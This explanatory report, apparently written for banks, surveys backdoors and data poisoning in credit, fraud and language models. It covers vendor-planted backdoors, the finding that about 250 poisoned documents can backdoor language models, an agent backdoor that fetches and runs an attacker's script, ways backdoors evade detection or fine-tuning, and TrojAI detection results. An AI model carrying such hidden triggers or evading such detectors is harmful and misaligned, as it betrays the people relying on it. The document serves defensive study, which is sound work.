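
No test of the finished model can therefore fully assure a bank that the model has no backdoor. The alternatives are to control how the model is built or to limit the damage it can do, but Snoogle could get around some of these measures.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where the data, code and weights came from and who changed them. Typically the vendor signs each file and the bank checks the signatures before loading the model. This stops an outsider from substituting another model, but it does not stop Snoogle from planting a backdoor, because the record would truthfully show that Snoogle trained the model and nobody altered it afterwards. Provenance helps against a dishonest vendor later, when the bank needs to know which other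 models came from the same source.

Reproducible training goes further. The bank, or a reviewer it trusts, repeats the training from the recorded data, code and random numbers and compares the result with the delivered model. If Snoogle added a signature check to the weights after training, the two models will differ. If it put the check in the training code, a reviewer might find it there. But if Snoogle supplied doctored random numbers, the repeat run will reproduce the Fourier backdoor.

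The bank should therefore choose the random numbers itself, after Snoogle has committed to the code and data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues say the vendor could instead prove that it drew the numbers properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided that at least one is honest. They also discuss cryptographic proofs that a vendor ran the agreed training, but producing these takes the vendor considerably more work than the training itself. These methods suit a vendor that only supplies computing power, and it is much harder to check one that also chooses the data and designs the model.

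A right to retrain lets the bank discard the delivered weights and rebuild the model with its own random numbers. This is usually cheap for a credit model with 100,000 records, but most banks could not do it for a large language model. Further training of the delivered model is not a substitute. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The converted network takes a majority vote among three copies of the original, so a small change to any single weight does not affect the output and gradient descent makes no updates. A bank might notice, however, that its fine-tuning had changed nothing.

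If Snoogle supplied the training records and they are poisoned, a retrained model may learn the same backdoor. The bank therefore needs to retrain on records from its own books or from a source independent of the vendor.

The bank has to secure these rights before it signs the contract, because the vendor can otherwise withhold its data and code as trade secrets. A promise that the model contains no backdoor is of little use if the bank could never prove that the vendor broke it. The bank can check whether the vendor has delivered the training data, code and input field definitions and trained the model with the bank's random numbers, so contractual duties to do these things are more useful.

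Restricting what the model may decide limits the bank's losses even if every other defence fails. If the model can approve loans of up to 5,000 pounds on its own, 300 cleaned applications can cost the bank at most 1.5 million pounds in principal. A separate rule that refuses anyone whose verified income cannot cover the repayments would stop many of these applications, because Snoogle's key has no effect on a rule outside the model. The bank can also round amounts and standardise addresses before they reach the model. This removes some of the small details that carry a signature or password, although Snoogle could respond with larger changes.

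These limits protect the bank's money better than they protect applicants. A cap on automatic approvals doesn't help someone on a vendor's secret blacklist. That person needs a way to challenge the refusal and have a person reconsider it without the model's score.

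## An experiment that backdoored language models with 250 documents

Snoogle could plant its backdoor because it ran the whole training process. Many attackers can only add records to data that somebody else will train on, so they need to know how many records to add. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data. Earlier work on large language models, for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training text. These models can learn from hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% could mean hundreds of millions of tokens.

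In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of the backdoors they tested depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI; the AI company Anthropic; and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In their main experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both a small model and one more than twenty times its size.

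### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each combination at random positions and repeated every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

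The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. An attacker could put such a trigger on a website to make a backdoored model useless whenever it retrieved that page. The team chose this behaviour largely because they could measure it in a pretrained model without further training.

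Their measure was perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token *t* | earlier tokens) )

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 200 means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 200 tokens at every step. The team had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the results. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

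With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The attack also worked every time with 500 documents, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Charts published by Anthropic show a final perplexity rise of about 240 for the 600-million-parameter model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others, so the extra clean text did not protect the larger models. In the two largest models, perplexity began to climb only after the models had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which is consistent with the attack failing at 100.

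Souly and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of the data directly. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. The attack succeeded at similar rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whether the poisoned share was 0.1% or 5%. It needed more examples only when many of them fell into the same training batch, the group of records a model processes before each update.

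### Poisoning during fine-tuning

A bank or hospital is far more likely to fine-tune a language model than to pretrain one. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, using OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. To make it switch to German in more than 80% of triggered cases, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The curve they fitted to these results is

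attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, a hundredfold larger dataset requires only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate, though the team warns that other formulas would fit similarly well. The training settings mattered more. When the team raised the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to sixteen times its lowest setting, the number needed fell from 90 to 20.

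Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but at an unpredictable rate. In Pythia, three ways of mixing in the poisoned data had all produced attack success rates near 100%, which then declined at different speeds over at least 1,700 clean training steps. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.

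Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. A hundred German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero in Pythia. But a bank that suspected a backdoor in its customer-service model would have to guess what the hidden behaviour was, which the team already knew.

### A harder target

Producing gibberish is a harmless behaviour that is easy to teach. Anthropic calls the tested behaviours "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models, or for backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training. Models with 13 billion parameters are small by current standards. The experiments also did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive all the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a product.

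In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and measured it after those stages. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", and a user's own request might include such a path.

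With 250 documents, the attack success rate was 0.0% at every model size. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests containing such a path. It issued the command in 50.9% of individual attempts. Later training on clean data did not remove this backdoor, and the attack worked better on larger models.

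This rules out 250 as a general threshold, but it does not refute the result for gibberish, because Hu and colleagues changed the behaviour, the style of the poisoned documents and the point of measurement together. Some of their figures also cast doubt on whether a fixed count applies to harder behaviours. With a rare character string as the trigger, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models. However, each figure comes from one training run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study differed severalfold.

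An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of attacks through website comment forms, estimates that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million web pages to place 250 documents in a web-scale dataset, a number that automated commenting could reach.

### Poisoned medical models

Language models can also learn false facts that they repeat without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues showed this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. According to the paper's figures for vaccines, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles increased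 harmful content by 4.8%. The team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a hospital that compared products by benchmark score would not have detected the poisoning. The researchers responded by comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. NYU Langone, the hospital system where team member Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, reports that this check caught 91.9% of malicious content in a simulation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five warnings was a false alarm. A hospital can run such a check without seeing the vendor's training data.

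It would also help against model poisoning. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights planted false biomedical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean records made a backdoor work. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everybody else in English.

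Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so training has no reason to connect German with the name in particular. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the influence of German, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. Their simplified model gives the strength of the backdoor as

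*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*nₚ* + *c*/(*a* + *q n꜀*))

where *nₚ* and *n꜀* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent training's resistance to connecting the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* ≈ 0.03, and 100,000 closely matching clean lists raise it to 0.76.

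The effect also appeared in a small image classifier and in a test with old-fashioned bird names, so it doesn't depend on number lists. It required enough poisoned examples, about 500 in the German test. The language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves.

A bank might miss a backdoor in a supplier's file if it fine-tunes a trial model on that file alone, because the backdoor might appear only after the bank mixes the file with its own clean records. The trial therefore has to use the full mixture.

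### What a reviewer finds by sampling

Suppose a dataset has *N* records, of which *k* are poisoned, and a reviewer inspects *n* at random. The probability of drawing at least one poisoned record is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ

If 250 records in a million are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 22% chance of containing at least one of them, and a sample of 10,000 has a 92% chance. At two minutes per record, one person would need almost nine working weeks to inspect 10,000.

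The reviewer must also recognise the record. If that happens with probability *r*, the chance of finding the poison is about 1 − (1 − *rk*/*N*)ⁿ:

| Records inspected | Recognises every poisoned record | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 71% | 22% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 71% |

Whether a reviewer would recognize poisoned data depends on the attack. Anyone would notice the hundreds of random tokens in the documents that Souly and colleagues used. In the earlier example of a lender with 1,000 poisoned loans among 100,000, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned loan, but that loan would look like any other repaid loan. The number lists in the German experiment contained no German, so a reviewer could have read every one without finding anything wrong. Automated filters can also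 miss harmful data. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests one and reports that it can overlook small sets of poisoned examples.

Larger datasets favour the attacker. If the dataset grows to ten million records and 250 poisoned ones are still enough, a reviewer who inspects 10,000 records has only a 22% chance of finding at least one poisoned record, even if they recognise every one they see. Restoring the original 92% chance would take 100,000 inspections, while the attacker would have no extra work.

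An institution that knows where each record came from can sample more efficiently by source. If all 250 poisoned records came from a supplier that contributed 20,000, a random sample of 240 from that supplier would include at least one of them with 95% probability. This is a practical reason to track the source of each record and to sample small or new suppliers more heavily than their share of the data suggests.

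### Thresholds stated as percentages

A reviewer can find no poison in a large sample even though the full dataset contains enough for a backdoor. If the reviewer inspects 10,000 records from a million, would recognise any poison and finds none, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.03% of the dataset is poisoned. That could still be 300 records, and 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

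A fixed percentage limit also allows more suspect records as the dataset grows. A limit of 0.1% would allow one in a set of 1,000, ten in 10,000 and 100 in 100,000. In the GPT-3.5-turbo test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough at all three sizes, so this limit would have blocked the attack on the two smaller sets and allowed it on the largest. A higher percentage is not always more dangerous, either. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples, the German backdoor was strongest with 30% poisoned and disappeared with 100% poisoned.

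Percentage limits are better suited to controlling general damage, such as that caused by errors and careless labelling. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned language models with matching clean ones and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

To guard against backdoors, a bank would do better to limit the number of unverified records from each source. It would have to work out the limits itself, particularly for language models, because US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI. 250 is a poor default because the number needed varies with the hidden behaviour and the training settings, and it may not apply to the decision trees that many lenders use for credit and fraud. Testers can estimate the number for the bank's own model by repeating a poisoning exercise with, say, 10,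 50 and 250 records and noting the smallest number that produces the hidden behaviour.

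## The TrojAI programme for detecting and removing backdoors

Sampling records does not help a bank that buys a finished model without its training data. The bank must judge from the weights and outputs alone whether somebody has planted a backdoor. The largest public study of this problem is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and ran test rounds from June of that year to December 2024. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes what the programme's detectors could and could not do, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

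### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and grouped them into 27 datasets. Most datasets were used for a competition round on one kind of task, such as classifying images, answering questions, steering a simulated vehicle or recognising malware. The largest models were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

In a typical detection round, the research teams received a set of models labelled clean or backdoored to train a detector on. NIST kept a test set hidden on its own machines. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran without an internet connection. The detector returned the probability that each hidden model had a backdoor, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so NIST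 held back another set of models to check whether they were tuning their detectors to the test set. In later rounds the training sets shrank, in some cases to one clean and one backdoored model, because a real defender seldom has hundreds of labelled examples.

The main metric was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, which makes detectors easy to compare, but a bank must still choose its own threshold.

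No round used lending data. The closest one used small neural networks that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious from 135 numerical features, such as the number of pages. To plant a backdoor, the testers chose 3 to 30 of the most influential features and set them to the most common or least common values in the data. Pleiter and colleagues built their triggers for loan data in much the same way.

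### Weight analysis

A backdoor must be stored in a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for traces of it there without running the model. The defender first collects models of the same type that are known to be either clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, software computes statistics such as the mean, spread, extremes and singular values (which describe the structure of a table of numbers). The defender then trains an ordinary classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using these statistics, and applies it to the suspect model.

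*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a simpler version that needs no knowledge of the trigger or of the model's outputs. It writes all the weights of a model as one long list *T* and estimates the probability of a backdoor by logistic regression:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*T* + *b*)))

Here *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the labelled models. Because *T* may have millions of entries, the method keeps only the thousand or so weights that best separate clean from backdoored models.

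Weights are hard to compare across networks because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Two networks can do the same calculation with their units listed in different orders, so the five-hundredth weight of one need not correspond to the five-hundredth weight of the other. Sorting each layer's weights by value avoids this problem. For digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards information about position, and on one set of networks that shared a pre-trained starting point it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

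Weight analysis takes little computing time once the defender has a reference set of labelled models. In the PDF round, one team's detector evaluated all the models in about ten minutes and reached an AUC of 0.99. The main expense is training the reference set. A bank could train a few hundred small credit networks, half of them poisoned, at little cost, but it could not do the same with large language models. The method also works less well on large models, because they have many spare weights that can conceal a backdoor. And it produces only a score, which doesn't show an investigator where to start looking.

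### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. In a common form of the method, the defender takes some clean inputs and searches for one small alteration that pushes nearly all of them to the same output. For a loan application *x*, the altered version is

*x′* = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·*v*

where *v* is a list of replacement values and *m* is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each field. A mask value of 0 leaves the field alone and 1 overwrites it. Starting from a random guess, the software adjusts *m* and *v* to minimise

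average error of *f(x′)* against the target decision + λ × (size of *m*)

The first term rewards alterations that produce the target decision, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises alterations that change many fields. The software repeats the search for each possible target. An alteration that is much smaller and more reliable than those found in clean models is a suspected trigger.

The adjustments follow gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, so the defender needs the model's weights as well as some clean inputs. Words can't be adjusted in tiny steps because there is nothing halfway between two of them. PICCOLO, a method from a team led by Purdue University, replaces the unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the software can adjust smoothly. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language classifiers.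 Decision trees have no useful gradients, so the method would need a different kind of search.

Scanning a model for backdoors can take too long to be practical. NIST allowed ten minutes, but existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one object-detection model because they had to consider so many combinations of objects, positions and target labels. The Purdue team met the limit by dropping unpromising combinations after a few steps, which cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

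Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion the more powerful of the two methods, especially for larger models. Selected results show how much both vary:

| Models in the round | Hidden test models | Weight analysis, AUC | Trigger inversion, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
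| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. Researchers in the programme also built a backdoor that evades this method by smoothing the model's response around the trigger, so that following the gradients no longer leads to it. In a credit model, the search would also first find changes such as raising income to 200,000, which would turn many refusals into approvals even without a backdoor. The defender has to set aside changes that should affect the decision and look for ones that should not, such as an exact loan amount.

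### Detection in language models

A language model can produce any text, so a defender cannot test every possible output, as they could with a model that only approves or refuses. But many backdoors make the model produce one fixed sentence, and the Purdue team's BAIT method exploits this. For each token in the model's vocabulary, BAIT adds that token to a set of ordinary prompts as the start of an answer and lets the model continue. The continuation usually depends on the prompt, but if the token begins the attacker's sentence, a backdoored model tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt. BAIT flags a model if it finds such a continuation with a high enough average probability.

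BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods. Three of the 125 were closed OpenAI models that the team had fine-tuned with backdoors. BAIT scored 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round, as did a method from the research institute SRI that looks for text the model has memorised unusually strongly. But the round had only 12 hidden models. If six of them were clean and a detector flagged none of those six, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

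The backdoors in that round were also unusually reliable, since NIST admitted only those that worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers tested the four top-scoring detectors on a separate group of models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case was about as good as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, the same kind of change had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Less reliable backdoors may still be useful to an attacker who can submit many loan applications, even if the trigger works only one time in three.

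These limits help explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect scores but still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The perfect scores came from models with fixed triggers and target sentences. A backdoor could instead respond to a topic, or make the model's answers subtly worse without repeating any phrase, and BAIT would then have no target sentence to find.

Linear probes are instead used to check a backdoored model's internal activity for signs that the current input contains the trigger. The researchers ran texts with and without the trigger through 40 language models and recorded the internal activity, a long list of numbers, after each layer. They averaged the lists for inputs that had set off the backdoor, averaged those for all other inputs, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction *d*, and a new input with activity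 *h* gets the score *d*·*h*. A high score suggests that the backdoor is active.

With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Most reached their full performance by about the fourth layer. They did best, at 0.998, when the attacker's sentence came straight after the trigger, and averaged 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. But the researchers had trained every probe on inputs containing the known trigger. A bank can build such a probe only if it knows the trigger, and in that case it could search its incoming text for the trigger directly. The 0.935 therefore shows that an active backdoor leaves a clear trace inside the model, but it does not measure how often anyone can find backdoored models.

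Newer research tries to detect backdoors without known triggers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for them in the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. This would suit a bank whose vendor has adapted a public model, because the bank can download the original. TrojAI's testers found that such a comparison made detection much easier, provided the original was clean. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses internal features that different backdoors have in common. *ToxScreen* (2026) addresses how a buyer can tell whether a language model is poisoned. Before relying on any such tool, a bank would want to know its false-alarm rate on clean models fine-tuned for banking work, because a detector developed on general chatbots may wrongly flag them.

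### Detectors outside their own round

A detector that does well in one competition may do badly on the next type of model. Teams could often reuse a detector's basic idea when moving from images to text, but adapting it took substantial work. Detectors transferred poorly even between rounds of image classification. When NIST tested detectors from one round on models from two others, one team's detector, which had done well in the August 2020 round, did slightly better than guessing on models from the next round and poorly on those from the round after. The team's later detectors transferred better.

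Overfitting to the public training models was also common. In the February 2021 round, one team made three successive submissions that performed very well on these models but poorly on the hidden ones. NIST found little evidence that teams had overfitted to the hidden test set through repeated submissions, so the leaderboard scores are reasonable estimates of performance on models of exactly the kind tested.

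Some methods did work in new settings. SRI's detector for simulated agents scored 0.99 in one maze-like environment and 0.98 in another without any adjustment. It measured how strongly each observation affected the agent's choices, which may differ less between tasks than raw weights do. Combining detectors from several teams also worked better than combining those from a single team, although the gain did not always persist on the final held-back models.

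A vendor's figure of 0.99 on malware classifiers is therefore weak evidence of how its product would perform on a fraud-detection network. The hidden models were also less ambiguous than those a bank will meet. A badly trained model can look like a backdoored one, so the testers left out models that fell short of a set accuracy. A loan model may be right only 87% of the time because repayment is hard to predict, and nobody in the programme measured how often a detector would mistake that sort of error for a backdoor.

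### Backdoors that nobody planted

Clean models can learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. In their hypothetical example, a model has learned to associate playing fields with schools, so an army could disguise a base as a school by building a football pitch on it.

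The final report is inconsistent about how much these shortcuts affected its results. According to its chapter on lessons learned, they often caused false alarms. But its researchers concluded from a detailed experiment on the September 2022 image round that the shortcuts did not appear to distort the scores. The researchers searched for small patches that would make a model misread traffic signs. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of the remaining patches comparable to the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

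Differences in training probably explain much of the disagreement. The models in the September 2022 round had adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to teach a model to resist them. Natural triggers were widespread in an earlier round without this training. The Purdue team wrote a filter that compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes and dismisses it if they are largely the same. It improved one scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41%. Most credit models have had no adversarial training, so a bank should expect the higher rate of false alarms.

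A natural backdoor still matters to the bank. If a branch once entered "999" as the months of employment for a group of excellent customers, a model trained on those records might approve anyone with that value, and an applicant who discovered this could exploit it. The bank would have to correct the data and retrain the model, as it would after an attack, but it would have no reason to suspect its supplier or check the supplier's other models for the same fault.

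### Removing a known backdoor

The later rounds tested removal. NIST scored each attempt by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀

*A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the corresponding clean accuracies. Cutting the attack success rate from 100% to 20% while clean accuracy falls from 90% to 81% gives a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying the two terms prevents a team from scoring well by destroying the model's clean accuracy.

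The simplest ways to remove a backdoor are to prune the units that seem to contribute to it or to fine-tune the model on clean data. Selective amnesia, a more drastic method, first trains the model on randomly labelled records until it has forgotten both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it on that task with a small set of clean records.

Backdoor mitigation worked well on image classifiers. The best reported method compared a network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images and corrected the activity where necessary. On backdoored models, it reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept clean accuracy at 96%. However, SRI used 288 labelled networks, half of them backdoored, to develop the method. Simple pruning left an attack success rate of 24% and cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%.

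Results for language models were much worse. The leading entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after its treatment. Another team reduced this to 41%, but its models then scored 25% on a four-option general-knowledge test, no better than guessing. *BackFlush* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) are attempts to remove backdoors from language models when the defender does not know the trigger.

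Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal of backdoors is an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean. Treatment also reduces accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor. The bank can usually retrain a credit model from trusted records instead. For a large language model, returning to an earlier version or switching to another supplier would normally be safer than keeping a treated model in a role where a working trigger could cause losses.

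### Eleven flags from 200 models

About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, and a bank's inventory will be nothing like that. The programme's researchers also ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Suppose that one model in an inventory of 200 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The expected number of flags is

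0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 199 = 0.90 + 9.95 = 10.85

On average, only 0.9 of these roughly eleven flags is correct, or about one in twelve. In a TrojAI-style set of 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, the same detector would raise 95 flags, of which 90 would be correct. The proportion is much lower in the first case because clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 199 to one.

To investigate each flag, someone has to trace the model's source, test any suspected trigger, look for it in past applications and perhaps retrain the model without the suspect data. If that takes a specialist five working days, eleven flags take 55 days, or about a quarter of one person's working year. There is still a one-in-ten chance that the detector has missed the backdoor.

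The assumed detector is a good one, with error rates that correspond to an AUC of about 0.98 if the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.93, the figure for trigger inversion on object detectors, would wrongly flag about 21% of clean models when set to catch 90% of backdoors. The bank would then have about 43 flags to investigate, roughly a year's work for one specialist.

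A second detector can reduce the number of flagged models to investigate. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about 1.3 of the 200 models would fail both tests on average, and about six in ten of those flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because a natural backdoor can cause false positives in both detectors. Weight analysis takes little enough computation to run on the whole inventory first, and trigger inversion can follow on the flagged models. If inversion produces a candidate trigger, an analyst can search the loan archive for it within hours and check whether people who used it defaulted unusually often.

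A bank can also increase the share of flags that are correct by narrowing the search. If ten of the 200 models came from a suspect supplier, and the backdoored one is known to be among them, the same detector would raise about 1.35 flags on those ten on average, and two in three would be correct.

### A red team or a certification body

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have models tested before critical use, either by a dedicated AI red team (staff who attack the organisation's own systems to find weaknesses) or by a certification body. Because no single safeguard is sufficient, they also recommend sourcing data carefully, checking its provenance, filtering inputs, maintaining ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring continuously. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, so organisations cannot rely on detection alone.

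The programme's experience suggests that a lender's red team could easily run a published detector but would spend its time adapting and testing it on the lender's models. The TrojAI teams that did well had to adapt their detectors to each new kind of model, and they could do so because NIST supplied labelled examples. A lender's team would have to make its own examples by training clean and deliberately poisoned copies of the lender's models, then measure the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate on them. This requires people who can build a backdoor as well as look for one, and a secure place to keep the poisoned copies so that none ends up in production.

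A small lender may be unable to justify this for a handful of models, and for purchased systems a shared certification body makes more sense. It could maintain large reference sets, examine models from many vendors, and notice when the same suspicious pattern appears at several banks. But a certificate would apply only to the version tested, so each vendor update would need a new one. Publishing the test models would also help attackers design around them, which is a reason to keep some hidden, as NIST did.

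## Testing and monitoring a fraud model that is retrained on its own outcomes

Banks may retrain a fraud model every month to keep up with changes in fraud, so a certificate for one version is soon out of date. But a bank that retrains its own model has the training data and the pipeline, and can therefore carry out a poisoning exercise as well as run detectors on the finished model.

Suppose the model scores payments, and the bank retrains it each month on the past year's transactions. The labels come from investigators, who review payments the model flags, and from customers, who dispute payments they did not make. Any payment not flagged or disputed by the monthly cut-off enters the training set as legitimate. The model's decisions therefore affect its next set of labels. If it misses a fraud and the customer does not notice in time, the next version learns to treat that fraud as normal.

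### Who can influence the labels

An outsider can influence these labels without breaking into any system. A fraud that gets past the model stays labeled as legitimate if the victim is slow to complain, and an account holder who is part of the scheme will never complain. Customers can also dispute payments they did make. If enough of them do so for one merchant, the model may start blocking that merchant's honest customers.

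Insiders can corrupt the training data more directly. An investigator can close a true alert as a false alarm, and an administrator of the case system may be able to change many outcomes at once. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024) points to insurance brokers and local branches, whose records may end up in the training data. A tired investigator can make the same errors by mistake, so a bank that finds false labels may not have been attacked.

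### Poisoning experiments on financial data

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated this feedback loop with 475,767 transfers from an Italian bank. The legitimate transfers were real. Frauds made up about 1% of the total, and most of them were synthetic. The team attacked six fraud models, including logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, and retrained them every one or two weeks over two simulated months.

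The attacker could watch the payments of 30 customers and send transfers in their names, but could not change any labels. Before sending a transfer, the attacker tested it on a substitute model trained on other data, which rejected about nine in ten. Frauds that the bank's model missed were labeled legitimate in that model's next training set, and the attacker then tried larger amounts.

An attacker who knew nothing about the bank's model stole between €41,995 and €349,876 on average, depending on the model and the strategy. The missed frauds made up only 0.01 to 0.02% of all transfers, or roughly 55 to 113 records. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model stole up to €1 million, and the bank detected none of the frauds.

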